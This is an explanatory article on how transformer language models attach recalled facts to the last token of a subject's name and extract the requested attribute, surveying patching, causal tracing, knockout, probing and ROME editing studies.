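# How language models attach facts to the tokens that name a subject, and how far relations are read out by affine maps

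## What it means for a fact to be attached to a token

The sentences "the agent protects the user from the company" and "the agent protects the company from the user" contain the same eight words but describe opposite goals. They involve the same concepts (an agent, protection, a user, a company) and differ in who is protected from whom, that is, in which party fills which argument role of the relation "protects". Detectors for "user" and "company" are therefore not enough to read a goal from the internal states of a language model, a program that predicts text one piece at a time. One also has to find where the model records the roles, if it records them in any one place.

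Recalled facts are an easier place to start than goals, and they are the best-studied case of relational content in transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, traces the search for where models store knowledge back to work on factual associations. Facts suit this research because the right answer is known and is often a single word, and because there are thousands of examples of the same form.

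*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is "plays the instrument" and the object is the trumpet. The prompt "Miles Davis plays the" supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. The trumpet is also an attribute of Miles Davis, meaning something true of him, as are his birthplace and much else. Hernandez and colleagues argue that for some relations the step from subject to object is close to an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector.

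A triple is ordered, so it has roles, but in most of these facts, such as Miles Davis playing the trumpet, only one assignment of roles makes sense. Users and companies can each protect the other, so success with facts does not automatically carry over to the opening pair.

### The machinery

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion). Both models are small and old by current standards, but much of the founding research used them. One name can take several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". At each token's position, the model keeps a vector called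 the hidden state, which every layer updates (48 layers in GPT-2 XL, 28 in GPT-J).

The update is an addition. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state $x$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention step and $m$ is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. Applying the equation over and over shows that the state at any layer is a running sum: the vector the token started with, plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added at that position so far. Later components can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component put in.

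The MLP works on one position at a time, with the same parameters at every position. Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over positions, takes the weighted average of transformed copies of the states at those positions, and adds the result to the state at the current position. So if the prediction at the end of "Miles Davis plays the" depends on "Davis", some attention head moved information from the position of "Davis" to a later one.

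In the models discussed here, attention also has a causal mask, which sets the weight on every later position to zero, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The state at "Miles" is therefore the same whether the next word is "Davis" or "Teller", and it can hold nothing about the trumpeter beyond what the first name suggests. "Davis" is the first position whose state can depend on the whole name. The same is true of the last token of any subject, which is why researchers are interested in that token. The state at "Davis" cannot depend on the later words "plays the", so it is identical in a prompt that goes on to ask for his birthplace. Unless the prompt puts the relation before the name, the question cannot affect what the model assembles about Miles Davis at that position.

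The mask also limits where the roles in the opening pair of sentences can appear. Both sentences begin "the agent protects the", so the model produces identical states for them over those four words. Any record of who protects whom from whom must appear at the fifth word or later.

The last token of the prompt, "the" in the Miles Davis example, is the prediction position. The model multiplies the final layer's state at this position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get a score for each token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Trumpet" can get the highest probability only if the information that favours it has reached this one vector by the last layer.

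### Patching a state, cutting a route

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with a state saved from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal states, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one state, such as the one at the landmark's final token after layer 10, with its saved counterpart. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the difference between the two landmarks passes through that state. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and position of interest.

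A patch detects only what varies between the two prompts, so it misses components that treat both alike. Patching in states saved from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the language of the prompt, and contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate the choice of attribute.

The direction of patching also matters. Copying states from an intact run into a damaged one tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while copying states from the damaged run into the intact one tests whether the states they replace are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why neither result implies the other. If the answer requires two components together, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one in a damaged run does not bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging only one changes nothing.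 Real models have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70 per cent of a lost contribution, so a small effect in a patching experiment is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

Meng and colleagues used a variant without a second prompt, which they call causal tracing. They add random noise to the subject's token vectors, which usually ruins the prediction, and then restore clean states at chosen places to see which ones repair it. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise on "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restored state has plenty of room to raise it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the method of corruption or the measure of success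 could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. The layer at which a restored state repairs the answer can also be misleading. A clean state at layer 20 already contains everything that the first 20 layers added at that position, so it may repair the answer even if layer 20 itself added nothing useful.

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions without directly editing the hidden states. In their running example, the model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They set the attention weights from the prediction position to the subject's positions to zero, in every head, across a band of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), and measure how far the probability of "Apple" falls. They repeat this with the band centred at different depths. A steep fall means that the prediction depends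 on information read directly from the subject's positions at about that depth.

Knockout also has limitations. Information may already have moved between positions in earlier layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, which is one reason to block a band of layers instead of a single one. It can also travel through an intermediate position. And these models rely on the first position of the prompt whatever token is there, so knockout overstates the importance of a subject that comes first. When Geva and colleagues left that position unblocked, the effects were smaller but peaked in the same way.

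### Decodable, used, stored

Saying that a fact "is at" a token may mean that an observer can decode the fact from the model's state at that token, that the model itself uses the fact from that state, or that the weights storing the fact have their effect at that token. These three claims need different evidence.

The usual evidence that a fact is decodable comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property from the hidden state. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a linearly decodable form, but Barez and colleagues stress that it shows little else. The probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property, and later layers may never use the information the probe finds. A sensible precaution is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much of the accuracy remains.

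To show that the model uses a fact from some position, the experimenter has to change the output by intervening at that position. Patching is the standard way to test this.

To say that a model stores a fact is to make a claim about its weights, which persist from one text to the next, whereas hidden states exist only while the model processes a text. No weights belong to a particular token, since the same MLP runs at every position. Meng and colleagues propose that MLPs in the middle layers, when they act at the subject's final token, take in a representation of the name and output memorized properties of what it names. They propose that attention in higher layers then copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

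A tiny network from the appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows how a quantity can be decodable but unused. The network takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, computes three internal values, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and outputs the second. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Replacing the 5 with 100 leaves the output at 9, because the output doesn't depend on the first value. A probe on that value still recovers $i+j$ on every input, but this doesn't show that the network produces its output by first adding $i$ and $j$ and then adding $k$.

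The same gap appears in trained language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final-layer state was tested only on trials where the model had answered wrongly. In one setting, it still picked out the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits hidden states into many separate features and compares those a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Many of the probe's features seem not to affect the output, though a smaller shared set influenced both the probe and the model's behaviour.

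The reverse, where a model uses information that a probe can barely decode, is harder to find, and the clearest case comes from images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count objects, then probed and patched it at every layer. In the middle layers, moving an object's state from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count only poorly from such states. In the final layers, probes on the object states exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those states had no effect. The experiment covers one small model on synthetic pictures, and a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would find. It therefore supports only the claim that a model can use information that is weakly decodable by a linear probe, but this is enough to show that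 a failed probe does not rule out use.

Where a model uses a fact can also differ from where it stores it, and here the evidence comes from facts themselves. Meng and colleagues had supported their storage hypothesis with an editing method, ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix so that the vector standing for the subject retrieves a new object. For example, an edited model places the Space Needle in Paris. If causal tracing finds the layers that store a fact, edits should work best at those layers. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and found that they did not. On a score where 100 per cent means that the edit raised the probability of the new object as far as possible, ROME averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every other layer they tried except the last. The correlation between the strength of the tracing result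 at a layer and the success of edits there was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most layers. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, the tracing result explained a further 0.1 per cent of the variation in edit success.

A successful edit is poor evidence of where the original fact was stored, since an edit can install a new association at layers that tracing never identified. This does not refute the idea that middle-layer MLPs store facts, and Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

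For the sentences about the agent, the model's weights may not store the fact at all. If the goal appears only in the prompt, the weights need not store that this agent protects this user, and the model has to infer the roles from word order each time it processes the prompt. A probe that labels the user as the protected party would then show that the roles can be decoded at the probed position. Patching can test whether the model acts on the roles from that position, ideally using a state saved from the sentence with the user and the company swapped.

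## Attributes gather at the subject's final token

A language model has to draw on its weights to recall that Miles Davis played the trumpet. On the leading account of factual recall, it retrieves much of the stored information about him before it processes the rest of the prompt. At the last token of his name, the early and middle layers add attributes to the hidden state, such as his instrument, his nationality and the music he played. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment. Because the hidden state is a running sum, it can hold many attributes at once, and the model can later pick out the one relevant to the rest of the prompt.

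If this account is right, an observer should be able to decode attributes from that state, the model should depend on the state for its answers, and the weights that supply the attributes should have their effect at that position. The evidence is strongest that models depend on the state, and weakest about which weights supply the attributes.

### Restoring the subject's state

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model gave the right object a probability of 27.0 per cent on average, and noise on the subject's tokens cut this to about 8.5 per cent. They then measured the indirect effect on the right object $o$ of restoring the clean hidden state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

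$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P(o \mid \text{noised subject, clean } x_i^{\ell}) - P(o \mid \text{noised subject})$$

Late states at the prediction position had a large effect, as expected. Middle-layer states at the subject's final token were also influential, which was a surprise. Restoring only the state at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

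Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately to find out which components were responsible. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's final token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

They also restored a clean state at the subject's final token while freezing the MLPs at that position to their outputs from the noised run. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. So a clean early state helps only if later MLPs can process it, and that processing is finished by the higher layers. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference. This is better evidence than the layer-15 result because it shows that the answer depends on how the MLPs process the name.

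The pattern was similar in models from GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). GPT-J differed slightly because attention in its first layers also had a strong effect at the subject's final token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) attributes this to the model recognising the name and joining its tokens. Freezing attention at that position did not shift the curve of effects, which suggests that attention there is not decisive in recalling the facts themselves.

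These are averages, and some subjects don't fit them. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive state is at "Windows", and the last word of the name matters little. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive state is at "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mainly on the title "Madame". Sometimes an informed guess from part of the name may be enough.

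Geva and colleagues reached a similar result without adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention from the prediction position to all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually survived if the token left open was the subject's last, but otherwise the probability of the answer typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent.

Neither method shows that the state contains attributes. Showing that requires reading the state directly, because a state that only identified the subject could also restore the answer if later layers looked up the attributes. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) swapped the state at the subject's token between prompts in four newer open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The answer followed the swapped subject 90 to 100 per cent of the time, even in early layers, where there has been little time for enrichment.

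### Reading attributes through the vocabulary

Geva and colleagues apply the model's own unembedding matrix to intermediate states, as if each were a final state, to rank every token in the vocabulary. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J include "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL are mostly uninformative ones such as "Jr", "Sr" and "era", but at layer 35 they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

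To go beyond examples, they needed a list of words connected with each subject. They searched Wikipedia for 100 paragraphs per subject and kept those with the subject's exact name in the text or title. They split the paragraphs into tokens and dropped duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. This left a set $A_s$ of about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL and 1,070 for GPT-J. If $T_{50}$ is the set of the 50 highest-ranked tokens for a hidden state, then

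$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would give a rate of about 2 per cent. At the subject's final token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50 per cent in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it is much lower at the subject's first token, the token just after the subject and the prediction position.

Some of the related words are available before the first layer runs. The highest-scoring token vector in each name has an average rate of 19.3 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 28.6 per cent in GPT-J, as expected for names that contain a token like "iPod". But the average of a name's token vectors scores only 4.1 and 11.5 per cent, so the model must add most of the related words later.

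Geva and colleagues tested which components add the attributes by zeroing the outputs of either the MLPs or attention at the subject's final token, for ten consecutive layers, and measuring the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP outputs reduced the rate by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Part of the 88 per cent may be general damage, because zeroing ten layers of output gives later layers an input unlike anything they normally receive. The contrast with attention is still large, and GPT-J showed a similar trend. The result also suggests that much of the attribute information comes from earlier layers than the middle ones that Meng and colleagues had emphasised.

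The attributes rate is a loose measure because it counts words that appear in text about a subject, whether or not they are true of it. GPT-2 XL's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The attribute that the prompt asks for is usually not near the top either. When attention brought the right answer to the prediction position, that answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's state. That is high in a vocabulary of 50,000, but far outside the top 50 tokens that the attributes rate counts.

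A more basic problem is that the unembedding matrix is fitted to the final layer, and earlier layers may represent the same attribute in directions that the matrix does not pick up. A low rate at layer 10 could therefore mean that the attributes are absent or only that this method cannot read them. Part of the rise might then reflect a change in how the attributes are represented. Geva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that the rate is low in the raw token vectors and still climbs over the last few layers, where the reading is more accurate. The whole rise is therefore unlikely to be an artefact, but this evidence doesn't establish the layer at which any given attribute arrives.

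A separate experiment avoids some of these problems by testing whether the model needs the enriched state. Geva and colleagues took the subject's states from an early layer of GPT-2 XL and fed them to attention in later layers, as if enrichment had stopped. The share of prompts in which attention delivered the answer fell by up to half. Similar substitutions at other positions had a weaker effect. The model therefore uses something that later processing adds to the subject's states, whatever the vocabulary reading shows at layer 10.

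### How a model joins and looks up a name

A probe can read a state without the unembedding matrix. In the series of posts *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team used probes to study one attribute, the sport an athlete plays. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the names of about 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. They wanted to explain the lookup in terms of individual neurons, the units inside each MLP.

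For a two-token name such as "Michael Jordan", they simplified the process to a short sequence of steps. Attention in the first two layers copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the state becomes roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a state from which a linear classifier can read the sport. With everything else removed, these parts still gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of names.

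The sum is an awkward starting point. Suppose that a linear detector for basketball players gives each name a score $s$. Because the input is a first-name vector plus a surname vector, the scores must satisfy

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If the detector scores both real players highly, it must also score at least one of the recombined names highly. The MLPs therefore need their nonlinearity to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either one alone.

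The simplest proposal was that single neurons do this, each detecting certain full names and adding every fact the model has stored about the person. In that case, none of the five layers should depend on another's output. The team replaced the signal from one MLP to a later one with its average value, and performance dropped significantly, especially for signals from layer 2. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics he played in.

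A third test measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than the two parts would predict. For a neuron's activation $a$, this excess is

$$a(\text{both names}) - a(\text{first only}) - a(\text{surname only}) + a(\text{neither})$$

which is zero if the neuron merely adds up the evidence from the two tokens. Among the neurons that feed the read-out of the sport, only about 23 per cent of the excess (the median) arose in the neuron's own nonlinearity. They inherited the rest from earlier layers that had already combined the names.

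The team's other proposal was that the first layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith", and later layers look up the code. A probe for the sport should then do no better than chance until the lookup begins, but its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, which would not be expected if the code were purely arbitrary. A weaker version of the proposal may be partly right, since most of the MLP outputs went 60 to 70 per cent of the way towards breaking the additive structure of the names. However, the team found this version very hard to falsify.

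They did find one neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing the neuron's output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", and it accounts for only a small part of the lookup.

The team concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the process, and their explanation is plausible. Learning that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help you work out that George Brett plays baseball. With no general rule connecting names to sports, there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find. The study covered only one kind of fact, and few facts compared with the roughly 10,000 neurons in each of the five layers, so it leaves open whether other lookups are easier to follow. It supports the claim that an attribute becomes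 linearly decodable at the end of a name, but it also shows that decoding the attribute is far from locating the weights that store it.

### Why successful edits do not show where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues thought that editing could close this gap. ROME, their editing method, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that takes in a key vector and returns a value vector. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the subject's final token, averaged over several contexts. An optimiser then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new object. The edited matrix is

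$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^{T}, \qquad \text{chosen so that } \hat{W} k_* = v_*$$

Here $C$ is a statistic of the keys that the matrix normally receives, and it helps limit interference with other memories. $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to $v_* - W k_*$, the difference between the new value and the matrix's previous output.

In GPT-2 XL, these edits worked best at the subject's final token, and they generalized best to rewordings of the prompt at around layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts. However, the formula can be applied with any key that identifies the subject, whether or not $W$ held the original fact, so an edit could succeed at a layer that contributed nothing to the original answer.

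The comparison also relied on averages over many facts. When Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing fact by fact in GPT-J, they found no relationship between tracing results and editing success. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit within layers 4 to 9. For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in the usual range still succeeded.

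Adding a false fact is arguably a different task from finding a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried editing tasks that were closer to finding. They erased the original fact, strengthened it, or changed the answer to whatever the model gave when noise hid the subject. In the task closest to causal tracing, they kept the noise and edited the weights until the model gave the right answer despite it. Across all these tasks and four editing procedures, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 per cent of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

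ROME succeeds almost everywhere, which may weaken the original comparison by leaving little variation for tracing to predict. This does not account for the other results, because the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average across all the tasks and procedures, leaving plenty for tracing to explain. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues measured tracing effects only at the subject's final token.

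This refutes the inference that the layer with the strongest tracing effect for a fact is the best place to change it, although much localisation research had relied on a similar one.

This result does not refute enrichment, because causal tracing concerns hidden states while editing changes weights. Restoring the state at the subject's final token still brings back the answer, and Hase and colleagues agree that tracing revealed the role of that position. Their experiments compared layers, not positions. On average, ROME works better at the subject's final token than at other tokens, although they caution that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence for this too.

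Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store any given fact, and that training happens to use some of them. A strong edit at one layer could then override what several others have contributed. They find this puzzling, since later layers should depend on receiving the right information at the right depth. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers, based on a finding that reordering layers changes a model's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues cite the opposite finding, that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model.

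*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that later editing methods, including AlphaEdit and PMET, build on the original localisation finding that early and middle MLPs play a decisive part in recall. But Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) write in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that it is still unclear how models store facts.

### How evenly a newer model enriches its subjects

Averages such as the attributes rate do not show whether a model adds every kind of attribute. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from OLMo-3-7B, an open model released in 2025. They read the subject's state with a linear map estimated from other subjects of the same type, using prompts of the form "Miles Davis is known for". The map contains no information about any particular relation, so it picks up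 what the subject's state makes available in general.

They then checked how often the correct object appeared among the map's top five tokens. It appeared for 71 per cent of subjects when the relation was the country a city is in, 42 per cent for a country's capital, 36 per cent for an athlete's sport, 12 per cent for a person's occupation and 1 per cent for a person's father or mother. The city and capital figures come from only 24 subjects each, and the others from hundreds.

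The scores tended to be higher for attributes that the model mentions unprompted. When Rohweder and colleagues had OLMo write freely about each subject, it mentioned a city's country in 96 per cent of cases and a person's father in 11 per cent. Across 14 relations, the correlation between score and frequency of mention was 0.57. Enrichment therefore seems to be stronger for attributes the model readily associates with a subject, so a fact may be true of Miles Davis without being prominent at the end of his name.

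A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. The test compares the map's output with the true answer, so the score also falls for parents the model never learned about. A top-five cut-off would miss an attribute that was present but less prominent, like the answers that ranked around 1,000th in GPT-2 XL. The subject's state also may not supply the whole answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that recall adds up several independent mechanisms that each favour the correct attribute.

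## How attention extracts the requested attribute

The state at the last token of "Miles Davis" may hold dozens of facts about him, but completing "Miles Davis plays the" requires only one. Geva and colleagues propose that the model retrieves it in two steps. First, information about the relation reaches the prediction position. Then, in the extraction step, attention heads at that position in later layers read from the subject's final token and add the requested attribute to the state from which the model predicts.

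Several experiments support this order of events. It is less clear how the relation promotes one attribute over the others, because some of the attention heads involved write the same attribute regardless of the relation in the prompt.

### What one head can contribute

A head at the prediction position multiplies the state there, $x_N$, by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector. It multiplies the state $x_i$ at each position by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key vector of the same length $d$. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets:

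$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad q = W_Q x_N, \quad k_i = W_K x_i$$

The head then adds $\sum_i \alpha_i W_O W_V x_i$ to the state at the prediction position, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are two more matrices. The subject's final token, at position $s$, contributes the term $\alpha_s W_O W_V x_s$.

In a prompt that names the subject first, the words "plays the" can affect this term only through the weight $\alpha_s$. The causal mask keeps them out of $x_s$, and the matrices are the same for every prompt, so $W_O W_V x_s$ is a fixed vector for each head and subject. The relation can turn a head's contribution up or down, but it can't make a head that reads instruments read birthplaces instead. If the relation selects an attribute by controlling what attention takes from the subject, it has to do so by changing the mixture of heads that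 attend there. (With the weights fixed, this read-out is linear in $x_s$ apart from some rescaling, which makes it less surprising that an affine map can approximate some relations.)

Heads can also read from the relation's tokens. A head that attends to "plays" might raise the scores of instruments in general without using the subject.

### Relation first, subject later

Geva and colleagues ran their knockout experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each. Blocking attention from the prediction position to the subject's positions cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent, most steeply in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other positions, which they treat as the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent at earlier layers. The relation's effect came at earlier layers than the subject's whether the prompt named the subject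 or the relation first.

These figures include the damage from blocking the prompt's first position. When that position was left open, the largest fall from blocking the subject was 40 per cent. The effect of blocking the relation's positions also shrank, dropping from about 20 per cent to less than 5 in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, although a clear peak remained elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation's positions at only one layer made no significant difference, so the model probably gathers relation information over several layers.

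Knockout shows when information moves, but not what it does after it arrives. To test its effect, Agarwal patched the prediction position in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. The prompts came from eight families, including capitals, official languages, past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols, and were all phrased like "The capital of France is".

To test for control by the relation, Agarwal copied the prediction position's state from "The official language of France is" into the prompt about France's capital. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "French", the copied state has changed which relation the model applies. To test for control by the subject, Agarwal copied the state from "The capital of Japan is" and counted the answer "Tokyo" as a success. Agarwal defined the start of control as the first tested layer where more than 40 per cent of patches succeeded, provided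 that the next tested layer also passed this threshold.

In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the relation took control at layer 6 and the subject at layer 18. Across all four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers, or 31 to 44 per cent of their depth. With thresholds between 20 and 50 per cent, the gap ranged from 4 to 20 layers, but the relation always came first.

In the relation test, "French" is also the answer to the prompt that supplied the state, so the patch might have copied the answer instead of the relation. Agarwal repeated the test with a state from the prompt about Japan's language. The model should still output "French" if the patch carries only the relation, but "Japanese" if it carries the answer. At the layer where the relation's influence peaked, 79 to 86 per cent of outputs were of the "French" kind and at most 11 per cent of the "Japanese" kind. The copied answer predominated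 only in later layers.

This is good evidence that the middle-layer state at the prediction position determines which attribute of France the model gives. Agarwal also reports a "competition" between relation and subject that peaks at the same layers, and counts the match as convergent evidence. The match adds little independent support, because the competition also uses a state from a prompt that differs in both relation and subject.

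A further experiment compared patching at two positions, using 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different subjects. In early and middle layers, swapping the state at the subject's token nearly always changed the answer, while swapping it at the prediction position changed the answer only about 2.4 per cent of the time. In late layers, swapping at the subject's token worked 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and swapping at the prediction position worked 88 to 97 per cent of the time. The switch came at about the layer where the subject began to determine the answer in the earlier test.

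The model has usable information about the subject from the start, but that information is at the subject's token. By the late layers, the information needed for the answer has already reached the prediction position, so changing the subject's token no longer changes the answer. Part of the late result follows from the architecture, since replacing the prediction position's state after the last layer must replace the answer. The depth at which the switch happens is the informative part.

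This is a single-author workshop paper with only 12 to 33 records per prompt family, and all the prompts are short fill-in-the-blank sentences. Every template puts the relation before the subject, so the state at "France" could already be adapted to a question about capitals. But any adaptation can't have removed the information about France's language, because the patched model could still output "French".

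### The answer in attention's output

If extraction works as Geva and colleagues propose, the attribute should appear in what attention adds to the prediction position. They multiplied each layer's total attention output at that position by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the model's final prediction. They call a match an extraction event.

In GPT-2 XL, 68.2 per cent of prompts had an extraction event in at least one layer, with an average of about two such layers per prompt. The MLPs at the same position produced the answer as their top token for only 31.3 per cent of prompts. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7 per cent for attention and 41 per cent for the MLPs. The extraction events occurred in the layers where blocking attention to the subject harmed the prediction most.

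Blocking attention to the subject's positions reduced attention's extraction rate in GPT-2 XL from 68.2 to 30.2 per cent, and blocking attention to the other positions reduced it to 31.5. The rate was 44.4 per cent when the prediction position could attend only to itself and the subject's final token, so these two positions account for much, but not all, of the extraction. Attention still extracted the answer for some prompts with the subject blocked, perhaps because information about the subject had already moved to other positions or because the relation alone made the answer a good guess.

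At extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state but first in attention's output, so attention does not seem to copy the most prominent word from that state. This jump in rank may overstate how much attention selects, though. If the unembedding matrix reads the subject's state poorly, the head may partly be translating the attribute into a form that the final layer can use.

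Some heads appear to contribute knowledge of their own. Geva and colleagues estimated which output tokens each head associates with each input token by computing

$$G = E^{T} W_{VO} E$$

where $E$ holds the model's token vectors and $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. An entry of $G$ is high if attending to one token leads the head to promote another. For 30.2 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head had the correct attribute among its top ten associations for some token of the subject's name. One head linked "iPod" to "Apple", for example. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45. A few heads that extracted answers for many different prompts each held hundreds of them.

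This complicates the view that MLPs store facts and attention only moves them. However, many of the associations are too general to count as facts about an individual. One head links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Yuan" to "Chinese", and for Philippus van Limborch the match was between "van" and "Amsterdam". Such a head can help a model predict where someone comes from even if the model has stored nothing about that person. The method is also approximate, because real heads read enriched states rather than raw token vectors.

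### Does the relation direct attention?

Chughtai and colleagues studied individual heads and found a less selective process. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, using 106 prompts that covered ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "is in the country of". Because the final state is a running sum of the components' outputs, they could calculate each component's direct contribution to every token's score. They also split each head's contribution into the part from the subject's tokens and the part from the relation's tokens.

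In some heads, almost all of the contribution to the right answer came from the subject. These subject heads tend to write the same attributes whatever the relation is. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". In other heads, the contribution came almost entirely from the relation. For "is in the country of", these relation heads raise the scores of many countries, by similar amounts whichever landmark the prompt names. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLPs at the prediction position also raise the scores of a whole category, without raising the correct member's score more than the others.

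None of these contributions has to identify the answer on its own. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", while relation heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 4 points and the others have 2, so the softmax makes "Italy" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as either of them. The real model's top three predictions for this prompt were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", in that order. The runners-up are a wrong country and a fact about the Colosseum that the prompt didn't ask for, as the additive account would predict.

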